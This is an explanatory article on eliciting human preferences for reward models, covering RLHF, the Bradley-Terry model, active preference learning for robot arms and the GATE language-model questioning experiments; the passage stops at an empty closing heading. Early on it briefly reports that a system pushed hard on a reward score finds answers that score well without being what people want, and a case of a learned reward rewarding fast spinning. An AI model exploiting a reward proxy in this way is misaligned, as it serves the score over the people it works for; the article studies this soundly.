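# Eliciting what people want for reward models: clarifying questions, concrete examples and confirmed test cases

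## How a reward model learns from people, and what it can miss

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an output of an AI system, such as an answer to a question or a movement of a robot, and predicts how good people would find it, expressed as a number. Developers build reward models for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for success, such as writing a kind reply or a funny poem. Most people can still say which of two poems they like better, and the reward model learns from judgements like these. Developers then use its scores to steer the AI system. A reward model can be no better than the judgements it learns from, so its quality depends heavily on elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to reveal what they want through questions, examples or both.

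Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they have the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better. A question that asks someone to choose between two outputs is called a preference query. The developers use people's choices to train the reward model, which is usually a language model with its final layer changed to produce one score for a whole answer. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

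The same scores have a simpler use in best-of-N sampling, where the system writes, say, sixteen answers to one request and returns the one with the highest score, with no further training. Either way, the reward model judges in place of people, who will never see most of the answers. Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people want, and that a system pushed hard to raise it tends to find answers that score well but aren't what people want.

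The deep-learning version of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers fitted a neural network to these choices and trained an agent on the network's scores. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

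### What developers collect now

According to Lambert's description of the trade in September 2026, paid workers produce most of the comparisons behind the leading language models. A labeller reads two answers and marks a preference on a scale, often with five points from "A much better" to "B much better", and sometimes with eight to prevent ties. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Consumer products supply more judgements through thumbs-up buttons and by occasionally showing users two answers side by side. A contract with a data vendor may run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and one worth about $500,000 is considered small.

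Developers now give much of this work to language models because they cost less than people. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while the same verdict from a language model costs less than a cent. Models now write most of the example answers that developers once commissioned from people. Academic studies get comparable results from machine-made preference labels, but the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and machine labels are the reverse. Some developers also replace the single verdict with a rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a list of criteria that a judge checks separately and whose scores add up to a weighted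 total. Outsiders can check little of this, and Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have published all of their human preference data together with how they collected it.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

People supply choices and the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as the exponential of a reward r, the chance depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

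P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise predicts how often one beats the other.

Training adjusts the model's rewards to make the recorded choices likely. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person picked. When the chosen answer's reward is 3 higher than the other's, the penalty is about 0.05. When it is 3 lower, the penalty is about 3.05, and the procedure adjusts the rewards to reduce it. After many thousands of comparisons, the network can also assign rewards to answers that nobody has compared.

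Since the model's predictions depend only on differences between rewards, adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The data are also only comparative. When a labeller picks the better of two wrong answers, the data record that it was preferred, but not that it was wrong.

The formula assumes that people choose according to a stable reward, so an answer's value doesn't depend on the day or on how many other answers the labeller has already read. It also assumes that people sometimes pick the option with the lower reward, more often when the two rewards are close, but that these errors are otherwise random.

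The assumptions rule out some patterns of preference. If A scores 1 higher than B and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. The model cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can only treat the three as near ties. It also hides disagreement between people. Suppose that 73 out of 100 labellers always prefer the shorter answer and 27 always prefer the longer one. The fitted gap is 1, the same as if every labeller chose the shorter answer 73% of the time, and the AI system is pushed towards short answers for everybody. Lambert makes a related point about real data sets, where low agreement among labellers may hide differences between them that the model then averages away.

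Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula to allow for people sometimes pressing the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. They assumed that one response in ten is random. With a reward gap of 3, the adjusted formula predicts a 91% chance that a person picks the higher-reward option, compared with 95% under the plain formula, and its prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap. This adjustment accounts for carelessness but not for changing preferences. Lambert says that human preferences drift constantly and may shift while a person works through a long run of examples that the model treats as independent. He still calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well. That seems fair where the errors are random, because more data will average them out, but more data won't reveal a preference that the comparisons never tested.

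### Three gaps between a request and a want

A choice between two outputs carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show why the person made it. To see how much this can leave out, suppose Anna tells an assistant, "Put the emails I need to answer today at the top."

Anna is selling her flat, and anything from her solicitor has to come first. She knows this but did not think to mention it. She can tell at a glance which messages from colleagues are urgent and which only sound urgent, but she could not write down the rule she uses. There is also a long letter from an old friend, with no deadline in it. She has not decided whether it belongs at the top, because she has never considered the question.

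Anna then compares two sorted inboxes and picks the one she thinks is better. If both put the solicitor's message near the bottom, her choice doesn't show where she wants messages from solicitors. If the inbox she picks has the friend's letter on top, we can't tell whether she picked it for that reason or because of some other difference.

Her request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several different intentions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) argue that preferences are hard to specify because people lack perfect insight into them, find them hard to phrase, and cannot foresee every odd case. Their example is a reader who enjoys articles about tennis. The reader may follow the professional circuit or may want a better serve, and a handful of sample articles would not show whether satire about tennis is welcome.

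*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted the designs by the kind of gap each one assumes. Its term "underexpressed" covers both the solicitor and the colleagues, since in each case Anna has an answer that has not reached the system. The two cases are worth distinguishing because she could state only one of the answers if asked. Ram and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi on the tacit knowledge involved in the other: "we can know more than we can tell". The friend's letter is what they call "indeterminate". They also describe details for which any reasonable choice will do, such as, perhaps, the order of two equally urgent messages. The system can choose a default for these without asking Anna. The categories describe what designers assumed about users, which may differ from what the users had in mind.

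### Which gap a question, an example or a test case can close

A clarifying question is one the system asks the person before acting, to learn something the request left out. Anna can answer "Is there anyone whose mail always comes first?" in a few seconds, and the system learns to put the solicitor's mail first. The question works because she knows the answer and can put it into words, and because the system happened to ask about the right thing. If it asked "What makes a colleague's message urgent?", she would give a rule she only half believes. If it asked in general terms about letters from friends, she may have no answer, or she may give a constructed preference, which she forms while answering and which depends on how the question is worded.

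*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) focuses on people who have not yet decided what they want. In its example, a user asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but cannot say what sort of tone when the assistant asks. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. After several more turns, the user works out that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

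To train assistants for such cases, Kim and colleagues built simulated users, language models that play people whose wants start vague and sharpen when the assistant shows or names something that fits. They then instructed two small language models to help these users discover their wants. Llama-3.1-8B mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users could not answer, and in a drawing task its discovery score, a normalised share of the wants uncovered, fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Qwen3-8B offered concrete options, and in creative writing its score rose from 35.2% to 39.0%. These results partly follow from the study's design, because the simulated users could not voice a want they had not yet discovered. In a test with people, 75 crowdworkers wrote with the competing assistants, and they were more satisfied and finished sooner with the one trained by this method. That comparison supports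 the training as a whole but does not isolate the effect of showing drafts.

Concrete examples suit preferences that Anna cannot put into words. She can look at two messages from colleagues and pick the urgent one, and her choices over several pairs may reveal a pattern she could never have described. Examples also help with what she has not decided, since seeing her friend's letter placed above a query about an invoice may make up her mind. Ram and colleagues point out two problems. A person choosing from a fixed set cannot choose an answer that is missing from it. And when a preference is still forming, different options would have produced a different preference, so the examples partly create what they were supposed to uncover. Examples are a slow way to learn about the solicitor, because they help only if one happens to include a message from the solicitor.

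Test confirmation means asking a person to accept or reject a concrete input together with its expected output. For example, the system might ask Anna, "Your solicitor writes at six in the evening and needs a signature by Friday. Should this go at the top of the list?" This method suits cases where the person already knows what they want but the system may have misunderstood it. Ram and colleagues observe that a wrong inference and a correct one look identical until somebody asks. A confirmed test case can therefore expose a detail that Anna left out, or pin down one instance of a rule she cannot state. It is most useful for an edge case, an unusual example where plausible readings of the request lead to different outputs. If Anna has not made up her mind, she will probably still say yes or no, and the system may record a passing whim as a requirement. Even a well-considered yes covers only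 that case, and the system has to guess how far it extends.

### What people say and what they choose

Anna might add a rule, unprompted, that everything from her manager is urgent. The assistant follows it, but over the next two weeks she leaves half of those messages until Thursday. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, in general terms. Her revealed preference is what her choices or ratings of actual outputs imply she wants. A reward model fitted to clicks estimates revealed preferences, while a written instruction conveys a stated one.

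Lambert relays an objection from development economics to letting people's choices override what they say they want. The objection is that what people choose is a fact about them and does not by itself establish what they ought to get. Anna's clicks would look the same under two different explanations. She may put off her manager's messages because she is tired, and still be glad to find them at the top. Or she may have overstated the rule, and would withdraw it if somebody showed her the inbox it produces.

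Any elicitation method therefore has to be judged on whether it recovers more of what the person wants and whether the person still wants it after seeing the outputs.

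## A robot that chooses which two movements to compare

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table by guiding the arm through the task ten times. They keep the mug upright and away from a laptop, but pay little attention to a person sitting beside the table, so some movements pass close to that person and others don't. These demonstrations could mean that the teacher doesn't care how close the mug gets to people, or that they had too much else to think about.

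*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a way to resolve this with preference queries. The algorithm works out which aspects of the task the robot learned badly from the demonstrations, shows the person two movements that differ in those aspects, and asks which is better. Researchers call this active preference learning, because the algorithm chooses its own queries instead of using whatever pairs are available. It can therefore avoid comparisons like Anna's, which was wasted because both inboxes put the solicitor's message in the same place.

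### A reward built from features

The method describes each movement by a short list of features, which are measurable aspects of the task. In the coffee scene, four of them matter: the mug's distance from the laptop, its distance from the person, its height above the table and how upright it is. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, added up along the whole path:

R(movement) = w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + … + wk × feature k

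Learning what the person wants then means finding the weights. This reward model has at most eight adjustable numbers, compared with millions or more in a neural network, so ten answers can improve the estimate substantially. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to no more than 1.

The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights and never settles on one. It starts from the demonstrations, treating weights as more plausible if the demonstrated movements score highly under them. This works for the laptop, which the teacher always avoided, but it produces a misleading weight for distance from people because the teacher wasn't paying attention to it.

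### Sorting the features

The robot next works out which weights to trust, using a procedure from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). A feature's value varies widely across demonstrations when people neglect it and stays similar when they attend to it, so the algorithm computes how much each feature varies. A spread in centimetres can't be compared directly with a spread in degrees of tilt, so the algorithm compares each feature's spread with those from simulated demonstrators, some of whom tried to control that feature and some of whom ignored it. It then picks the set of neglected features that best explains the pattern of variation across all the features.

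A feature that has no bearing on the task, such as the distance from an apple on the table, should also show a wide spread. To screen out such features, the researchers asked GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. They asked ten times per feature and took the majority answer.

In the mug example, this process should mark the laptop, the table and the mug's tilt as well taught, and the apple as irrelevant. It should mark the distance from the person as underspecified, because the demonstrations fit many different weights for it.

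### The informed prior

A prior is the probability distribution over the weights before any new answers arrive. Standard active preference learning would start with the distribution learned from the demonstrations, including its mistakes, and use its first queries to correct them. Merker and colleagues instead use an "informed prior", which they make by approximating that distribution with a bell curve and then editing the curve.

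For well-taught features, the informed prior keeps the estimate from the demonstrations along with its uncertainty. For underspecified features, it replaces the estimate with a flat distribution, so that only the person's answers determine the weight. For irrelevant features, it pulls the weight towards zero. At full strength, this pull matches the typical certainty about the well-taught features, but it is weaker when the language model's verdicts differ. If nine of the ten verdicts are that the apple is irrelevant, the pull has nine tenths of its full strength.

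The pull towards zero helps keep the algorithm from learning from coincidences. Without it, the algorithm might learn to avoid apples if the teacher's movements happened to pass far from the apple whenever they passed far from the laptop. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) documents this kind of error in simulated robots. In one task, the learned reward encouraged an arm to spin fast, although the true reward depended only on reaching a target with little effort. Removing the irrelevant features generally helped.

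### Choosing the pair with the highest information gain

The algorithm now needs a measure of how much it can expect to learn from a query. It uses information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, wrote it in a form that is easy to interpret:

Information gain = H(answer) − average over possible weights of H(answer, given the weights)

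H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice between two options, where one has probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 50:50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90:10 choice has 0.47 bits, and a choice whose outcome is certain has 0. The first term in the formula for information gain measures how hard it is for the algorithm to predict the person's answer. The second measures how uncertain the answer would still be if the algorithm knew the person's weights exactly, which is high when the two options are nearly equal in value. A good query therefore has an answer that is hard for the algorithm to predict but easy for the person to give.

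Suppose only two hypotheses remain about what the person wants, and both are equally likely. The person wants the mug either to stay away from people or to pass close to them, perhaps so that someone can reach it. In both cases, the person wants the mug to avoid the laptop.

The robot could show two movements that pass the person at the same distance, with movement A far from the laptop and movement B close to it. Under both hypotheses, the person picks A with a probability of 90%. The entropy of the answer is 0.47 bits both overall and under each hypothesis, so the information gain is 0 bits, and the two hypotheses remain equally likely whichever movement the person picks.

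Now suppose that both movements avoid the laptop, but A stays far from the person and B passes close. The person has a 90% chance of picking A under one hypothesis and a 10% chance under the other. The average chance of A is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. The second term is still 0.47 bits, because the person would be fairly sure of their choice under either hypothesis. The information gain is 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. If the person picks A, the first hypothesis becomes 90% likely.

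Indifference is harder to detect. If the second hypothesis were that the person doesn't care about the distance, it would predict A with 50% probability, and the same pair would yield only about 0.15 bits.

The real algorithm does this calculation with many sampled sets of weights and picks the pair with the highest result. Under the informed prior, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so the two movements in a chosen pair tend to differ in those features.

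Most of this method comes from earlier work. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had an algorithm generate pairs of driving manoeuvres, choosing each pair to rule out as large a volume of possible reward weights as it could. In simulated driving, this found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries. Bıyık and colleagues then showed a flaw in the volume criterion. It gives the best possible score to a pair of identical movements, because nobody can predict which one the person will pick. In practice, it often led to near-identical pairs. They give the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

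In the user studies, 15 people answered queries about simulated tasks and 12 answered queries about a real robot arm. Participants rated the queries chosen by information gain as easier to answer. In the two simulated tasks, they also compared the final results and preferred the movements learned from those queries.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of starting from demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons. A demonstration gives a little information about many aspects of the task, and a comparison can then isolate one of them. Merker and colleagues also use demonstrations first and comparisons second, but they change what happens between the two.

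### Telling the person where to look

The last component is an explanation that directs the person's attention. Before the comparisons, the person reads that the robot is uncertain about a feature, such as the distance to the human, and then the request "Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories."

The explanation also changes how the algorithm uses the answers. Normally, it applies the Bradley-Terry model to the full reward of each movement. After an explanation, it uses only the named feature in the calculation, on the assumption that the person looked at nothing else. If the named feature is distance from people and the person picks a movement that stays far away but tilts the mug, the algorithm learns about distance and doesn't infer that tilting is fine.

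### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people in two scenes. In one, a robot arm carries a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. In the other, it carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person and below an overhead rack. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects, such as a banana or a fork. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features and then answered preference queries. Each scene had four single features and six pairs that could be ignored, which made 20 configurations across the two scenes.

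To score a learned reward, the researchers took the 20 test movements it ranked highest, averaged their true reward, and normalised the result by the range of true rewards in the test set. They compared the informed prior with standard active preference learning, randomly chosen queries, and a method that aimed its queries at the underspecified features but kept the misleading starting distribution. They also tested partial versions of their method.

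The informed prior recovered the true reward faster than these alternatives. Averaged over all 20 configurations, it scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance from the person and the direction the utensil pointed. The averages are a better guide to what a user could expect, because that gap is the best result among many combinations of scene, neglected features and number of queries.

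Replacing the starting distribution with an unedited bell curve gave slightly worse results than the standard method. Pulling only the irrelevant weights to zero helped, but less than the full informed prior. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding what the demonstrations appeared to show about neglected features. But if the algorithm misclassifies a well-taught feature as underspecified, it discards a good estimate and needs several answers to rebuild it.

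Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. With the informed prior, they made little difference when there were two neglected features. When there was only one, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined. With the standard prior, performance with explanations levelled off below that of the standard method without them.

The limit on the total size of the weights is part of the reason. Every answer concerned the distance from people, so the weight on that distance kept growing. Once it reaches 0.9, for example, the squares of the other weights can add up to at most 0.19, which limits their combined length to 0.44. The weight on the laptop then has to shrink, although nobody has said that the laptop matters less, and no later answer can restore the balance.

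### Results with twelve people

Twelve participants then compared movements in the coffee scene on a screen. Each participant tested the standard and informed priors, both with and without explanations. For each of these four combinations, they answered ten queries on each of two tasks, for a total of 80 answers per person. The demonstrations had left out the distance from the laptop in one task and the distance from the person in the other.

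After ten queries, the informed prior and the explanations had each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Either one alone gave about the same benefit, but the combination did best, and each had a larger effect when the other was present. With explanations, participants also found the queries easier to understand and answer, and their workload rating fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. However, they did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference.

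The design made success easier than it would be in a home. A simulated teacher gave the demonstrations instead of the participants, and everyone started from the same ones. The researchers also supplied the correct sorting of the features, so the study didn't test the diagnosis the method depends on. At the start of each condition, they told participants the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and from the person. The score measured how well the algorithm recovered these assigned goals from people's answers, so it can't show whether the method would recover what participants themselves want, or whether they would be happy with the resulting robot.

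It is also unclear why explanations helped real people under the standard prior but held back simulated ones. The plateau in the simulations may matter only after more than ten queries. Or the simulated person may have weighed every feature correctly without help, which real people may find difficult.

The researchers also tested the learned rewards on a real robot arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the standard method still moved the knife substantially closer to the cat after ten queries than the informed prior did.

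### Wants that no feature describes

This method assumes that someone has already listed the right features. If the person hates it when the arm passes over their paperwork, and no feature measures that, the algorithm can't represent the preference. It won't deliberately choose a pair of movements to test for it, and if a pair happens to differ in this way, it will attribute the person's choice to something else. The same problem arises with the solicitor in Anna's inbox.

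A listed feature can also be a poor measure of what people care about. In the kitchen test, the stove feature recorded the distance to the centre of the cooktop. Because a stove is large, the arm could pass near its edge and still score well.

The language model's filter adds a bias towards common tastes, because the model is instructed to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. If someone worries about a particular bowl because it belonged to their grandmother, the algorithm would still start with a weight near zero for the bowl. Without explanations, their answers could gradually correct this, but with explanations the algorithm ignores the bowl when it interprets their choices, so their answers can't correct the weight.

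Other researchers try to learn the features as well. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) calls it "often unrealistic" to assume that the correct features are known in advance. It uses people's spoken or written corrections to specify the features, and demonstrations to set their weights. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an older technique in which a person teaches a new feature by example. To convey "above the laptop", the person guides the arm from a position over the laptop to one beside it, and a neural network learns a quantity that decreases along that path. Both approaches require the person to notice that something is missing, which active preference learning was meant to make unnecessary.

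### Does the explanation sharpen the answer or change it?

Telling people to focus on one feature can help them answer clearly, but it can also change their answer. Merker and colleagues saw signs of this in their earlier study, where twelve people guided a real arm by hand. When the robot said its problem was the distance from the person, participants became less consistent about everything else. The arm's distance from the laptop varied more than three times as much as it did without guidance.

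They also understood the request in opposite ways. Some thought it meant showing a safe working distance and moved closer to the named object than before, while others moved as far away from it as they could.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed that information on the screen can shift people's choices even when the goal is fixed. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. One group also saw how many points each route had earned, and another saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Nobody told either group to use these numbers, but both made choices that fit the measure they saw more closely than a control group that saw neither. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this useful because an algorithm learns better rewards when people choose in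 the way it assumes. The same argument supports the explanations in the robot study, where the algorithm can take into account what it asked people to look at.

The argument is weaker when people have no assigned goal to return to. In the food experiment in *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices*, people chose a larger share of healthy foods when they were directed to think about health consequences. Someone who picks fruit over cake under that instruction may have remembered something they care about, or may just have done as asked.

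The robot's algorithm cannot distinguish these cases, and its use of the Bradley-Terry model makes the problem worse. A person who looks only at distance can pick the farther movement every time. Under the model, such consistent choices imply a large difference in reward, so following the instruction looks like a strong preference. The robot has to estimate how much distance matters to the person compared with a steady mug or a shorter route, and an answer about distance alone gives little information about that. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without help.

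Merker and colleagues propose widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but they have not tested when or how to do so. In their earlier paper, they also suggest that the robot could name the feature it is uncertain about and ask whether it matters before requesting any demonstrations. The robot could ask the same question before the comparisons. This would help most with people who don't care about the feature, since a single comparison reveals little about their indifference and telling them to focus on the feature may hide that indifference entirely.

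## Questions, invented examples and written instructions compared: the GATE experiments

The robot in the coffee scene could learn only about features its designers had listed. A language model needs no such list, because it can ask about anything it can put into words. Li and colleagues had a language model question people about what they wanted and then predict their decisions, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). They released a preprint in October 2023 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

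After five minutes of questions, the language model in GATE reads the transcript and estimates how likely the person is to say yes to a new article or a new email address. This estimate serves as a reward score for that person only, though GATE doesn't train a reward model in the usual sense.

### Four kinds of elicitation

Li and colleagues classify methods along two axes. A method is interactive if later queries can depend on earlier answers, and passive if the person must supply everything at once. It is example-based if the person labels examples, and free-form if they can also give instructions and explanations in their own words.

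| | Example-based | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Supervised learning | Prompting |
| Interactive | Active learning | GATE |

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that people have labelled. The comparisons used to train most chatbots are also supervised learning, since labellers usually judge pairs that someone else has fixed in advance. The robot's method of choosing pairs of movements is a form of active learning. Prompting means writing an instruction, like Anna's request about her inbox.

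The columns overlap more than the table suggests. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) points out that "What is the label for this input?" is itself a question, so a system that can ask any question can also ask for labels. One of the three versions of GATE asks for them.

### Effort against agreement

A good method should learn a lot about people without wearing them out. Li and colleagues write this as a quantity to minimise, averaged over people:

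α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here f stands for the person's decisions, s for what they wrote or answered, and f̂(s) for the predictor based on s. C is the person's effort, measured for example by the number of words they typed. A is the average gap between the person's decisions and the predicted ones, so a lower value means closer agreement. The weights α and β set how much effort a given improvement in agreement is worth.

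Suppose one method takes 50 words and gets 20% of decisions wrong, while another takes 300 words and gets 15% wrong. If β is 1 and each word adds 0.001 to the total, the totals are 0.25 and 0.45, so the shorter method is better. If each word adds only 0.0001, the totals are 0.205 and 0.18, so the longer method is better.

The researchers gave every method the same five minutes, compared how well the predictions agreed with people's decisions, and asked about effort separately. They didn't minimise the sum above, so they didn't have to choose α and β.

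### Three ways of asking

Before each query, the language model received a description of the task, the conversation so far and an instruction to produce whatever would reveal the most. Unlike the robot, it did not calculate information gain. Its instructions were only to cover new ground and to keep any questions short and free of jargon. In early trials, people could converse freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or lost track of the task after the latest reply, so the researchers restricted it to one type of query per conversation.

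In the first version, the model invents examples for the person to judge. Li and colleagues reproduce one transcript about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The model described someone who takes it from a large company to feed their family. The participant had no problem with that, but would object if the motive was revenge on the company. The participant raised revenge unprompted, and a simple yes would not have revealed that distinction.

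The second version uses yes-or-no questions, which can be more general than an example. For one participant, the model generated a question about whether to allow email addresses with subdomains or special characters. The participant said yes to subdomains and underscores but no to plus signs. People could answer at any length in all three versions, so this participant could answer each part of the question separately.

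The third version asks open questions. The model asked one participant which online communities they took part in and why. The participant said Reddit, because they disliked generic feeds and followed many specialised forums, and the model then asked which forums. An open question can bring up a topic that nobody thought to list, but it is the hardest kind to answer.

### The experiment

The study had 388 participants in three domains. In the news domain, 183 people told the system what they like to read, while 121 others discussed the stolen bread and 84 discussed what a valid email address looks like. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and some of the email group came from computer science programmes at American universities. Each person used one method, which left 30 or 31 people per method for news and bread and 19 to 26 for email.

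In all three domains, the researchers compared the three versions of GATE with written instructions, which participants had up to five minutes to write, describing their preferences. In the news domain, they also compared GATE with two ways of labelling examples. Some participants labelled articles drawn at random from a collection of 160,000, and others labelled articles that an active learning method had chosen to cover 15 clusters of content.

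Each participant then judged a fixed set of test cases: 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 predicted those judgments after reading what the person had written. Li and colleagues used the June 2023 version for both asking and predicting, so their results describe a model now more than three years old.

For every test case, GPT-4 stated the probability that the person would say yes. The score, p(correct), is the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. If it said 0.8, the score is 0.8 for a yes and 0.2 for a no. The researchers calculated the average score after each minute of conversation, subtracted GPT-4's score with no information about the person, and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area is larger when a method elicits useful information early.

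They had first tried asking GPT-4 for yes-or-no predictions, but it sometimes gave the same answer for the whole test set. Using probabilities avoids this problem, but p(correct) rewards overconfidence. If a person has a 70% chance of saying yes, a predictor that gives the true probability of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while one that gives 1.0 scores 0.70. Part of a gain in p(correct) could therefore come from a long transcript making GPT-4 more certain, without making it better at telling the cases apart.

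Li and colleagues also calculated the AUROC, which avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the cases a person accepts tend to get higher probabilities than the ones they reject. The general pattern held, but the gains were smaller, particularly for open questions, and the results varied more, so fewer differences were significant. The researchers attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities, which are hard to compare from one test case to another.

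### Where asking helped

Open questions did best in the news domain, where they significantly outperformed written instructions and both kinds of labelling, plausibly because reading tastes range widely. A reply about someone's hobbies can help predict their interest in many articles, while a label on one article about tennis is little help in predicting their interest in an article on cookery.

In the bread domain, all three versions of GATE did significantly better than no information, but none differed significantly from a written instruction. With about 30 people per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. People with five minutes to think about one narrow moral question may also be able to write down most of what matters to them.

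In the email task, open questions significantly outperformed written instructions, but only invented addresses did significantly better than giving GPT-4 no information about the person. Written instructions made its predictions slightly worse than no information did, so much of GATE's advantage over them in this task may come from avoiding that harm.

GATE's benefit was mostly speed. On the final score alone, after five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but fewer of the differences were significant. Its scores rose quickly and then levelled off, so further questions of the same kind may not be worth the person's time.

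Participants found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing an instruction, and often less so, especially when they only had to judge examples or answer yes or no. They also tended to overrate their own instructions. People who wrote an instruction about their news preferences rated its coverage of those preferences at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread domain, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

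The preprint covers the same participants but emphasizes different results. In it, Li and colleagues counted GATE as better than written instructions in six or seven of ten settings, depending on the measure, and highlighted yes-or-no questions, which were ahead of written instructions in all three domains. The ICLR version leads with open questions and describes the bread result as a match, which is more informative than a count that includes non-significant wins.

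The two versions also describe the email task differently. The preprint presents it as gathering requirements for software, and the later version presents it as finding out what a person understands about a subject, for instance before teaching it. Participants were told to go by their intuition about which strings look like email addresses. The task therefore measures a mixture of belief and preference, so the news domain is the cleaner test of whether a system can learn what someone wants.

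### The address that ended in .edu

One participant in the email task wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk", but then accepted user@domain.edu when it appeared among the test cases. A predictor that follows the written rule would wrongly reject that address.

Li and colleagues suggest that conflicts like this one may explain why written instructions lowered the score, though they don't rule out chance. They observed that some participants' stated preferences differed from their later judgements, but they don't report how many. The participant may have been thinking of familiar endings and forgotten about universities. In that case, the rule was a careless summary of a stable view, and showing the person one academic address would have been enough to correct it. Or the person may have had no view about .edu until they saw it. A single later judgement isn't enough to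 distinguish these explanations from each other or from criteria drift, in which grading outputs changes the grader's criteria.

When a participant's earlier answers conflict with their later judgement of a test case, the later judgement always counts as correct in the scoring. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition in such cases, but couldn't check whether they did. If a participant forgot to include an ending in their rule, it seems right to let the example override the rule. It would be less clear if someone wrote that they wanted to avoid celebrity gossip and then picked an article about a celebrity's divorce.

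Some apparent conflicts are the predictor's mistake. Another participant answered no when the model asked whether an address should contain at least one full stop after the @ sign, and later accepted user@domain.edu. The two answers are compatible, since a person who doesn't require a full stop can still accept an address that has one, but Li and colleagues treat the first answer as noise. The original GPT-4 correctly predicted that the person would accept the address. GPT-4o, a later model that the researchers tried as a predictor for the ICLR version, inferred from the no that the person would reject it.

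### Whether the conversation changed people's judgements

Like the robot's explanations, a language model's questions could change people's answers. To check, Li and colleagues compared people who had talked to the model with people who had only written an instruction. For each test case, they plotted the share of yes answers in one group against the share in the other. The points lay close to the line where the shares are equal, and they concluded that the conversations had not shifted people's preferences.

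The comparison can detect a shift in one direction, but changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 15 of 30 people would accept an article before any conversation. If the conversation leads five of them to reject it and five of the others to accept it, the share of yes answers is still 50%, although a third of the group changed their minds. The study can't detect these changes because each person judged the test cases only once, after the elicitation.

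Small groups limit the check further. In the news domain, about 90 people had used GATE and 30 had written an instruction. If opinion on an article were evenly divided, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points between the groups, although a consistent shift across many articles would be easier to detect. The comparison group had also spent up to five minutes describing its preferences, which might have changed them. A stronger test would have the same people judge the cases before and after the conversation. A second group would judge them twice without a conversation, to show how often people's answers change anyway.

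### Simulated people in place of real ones

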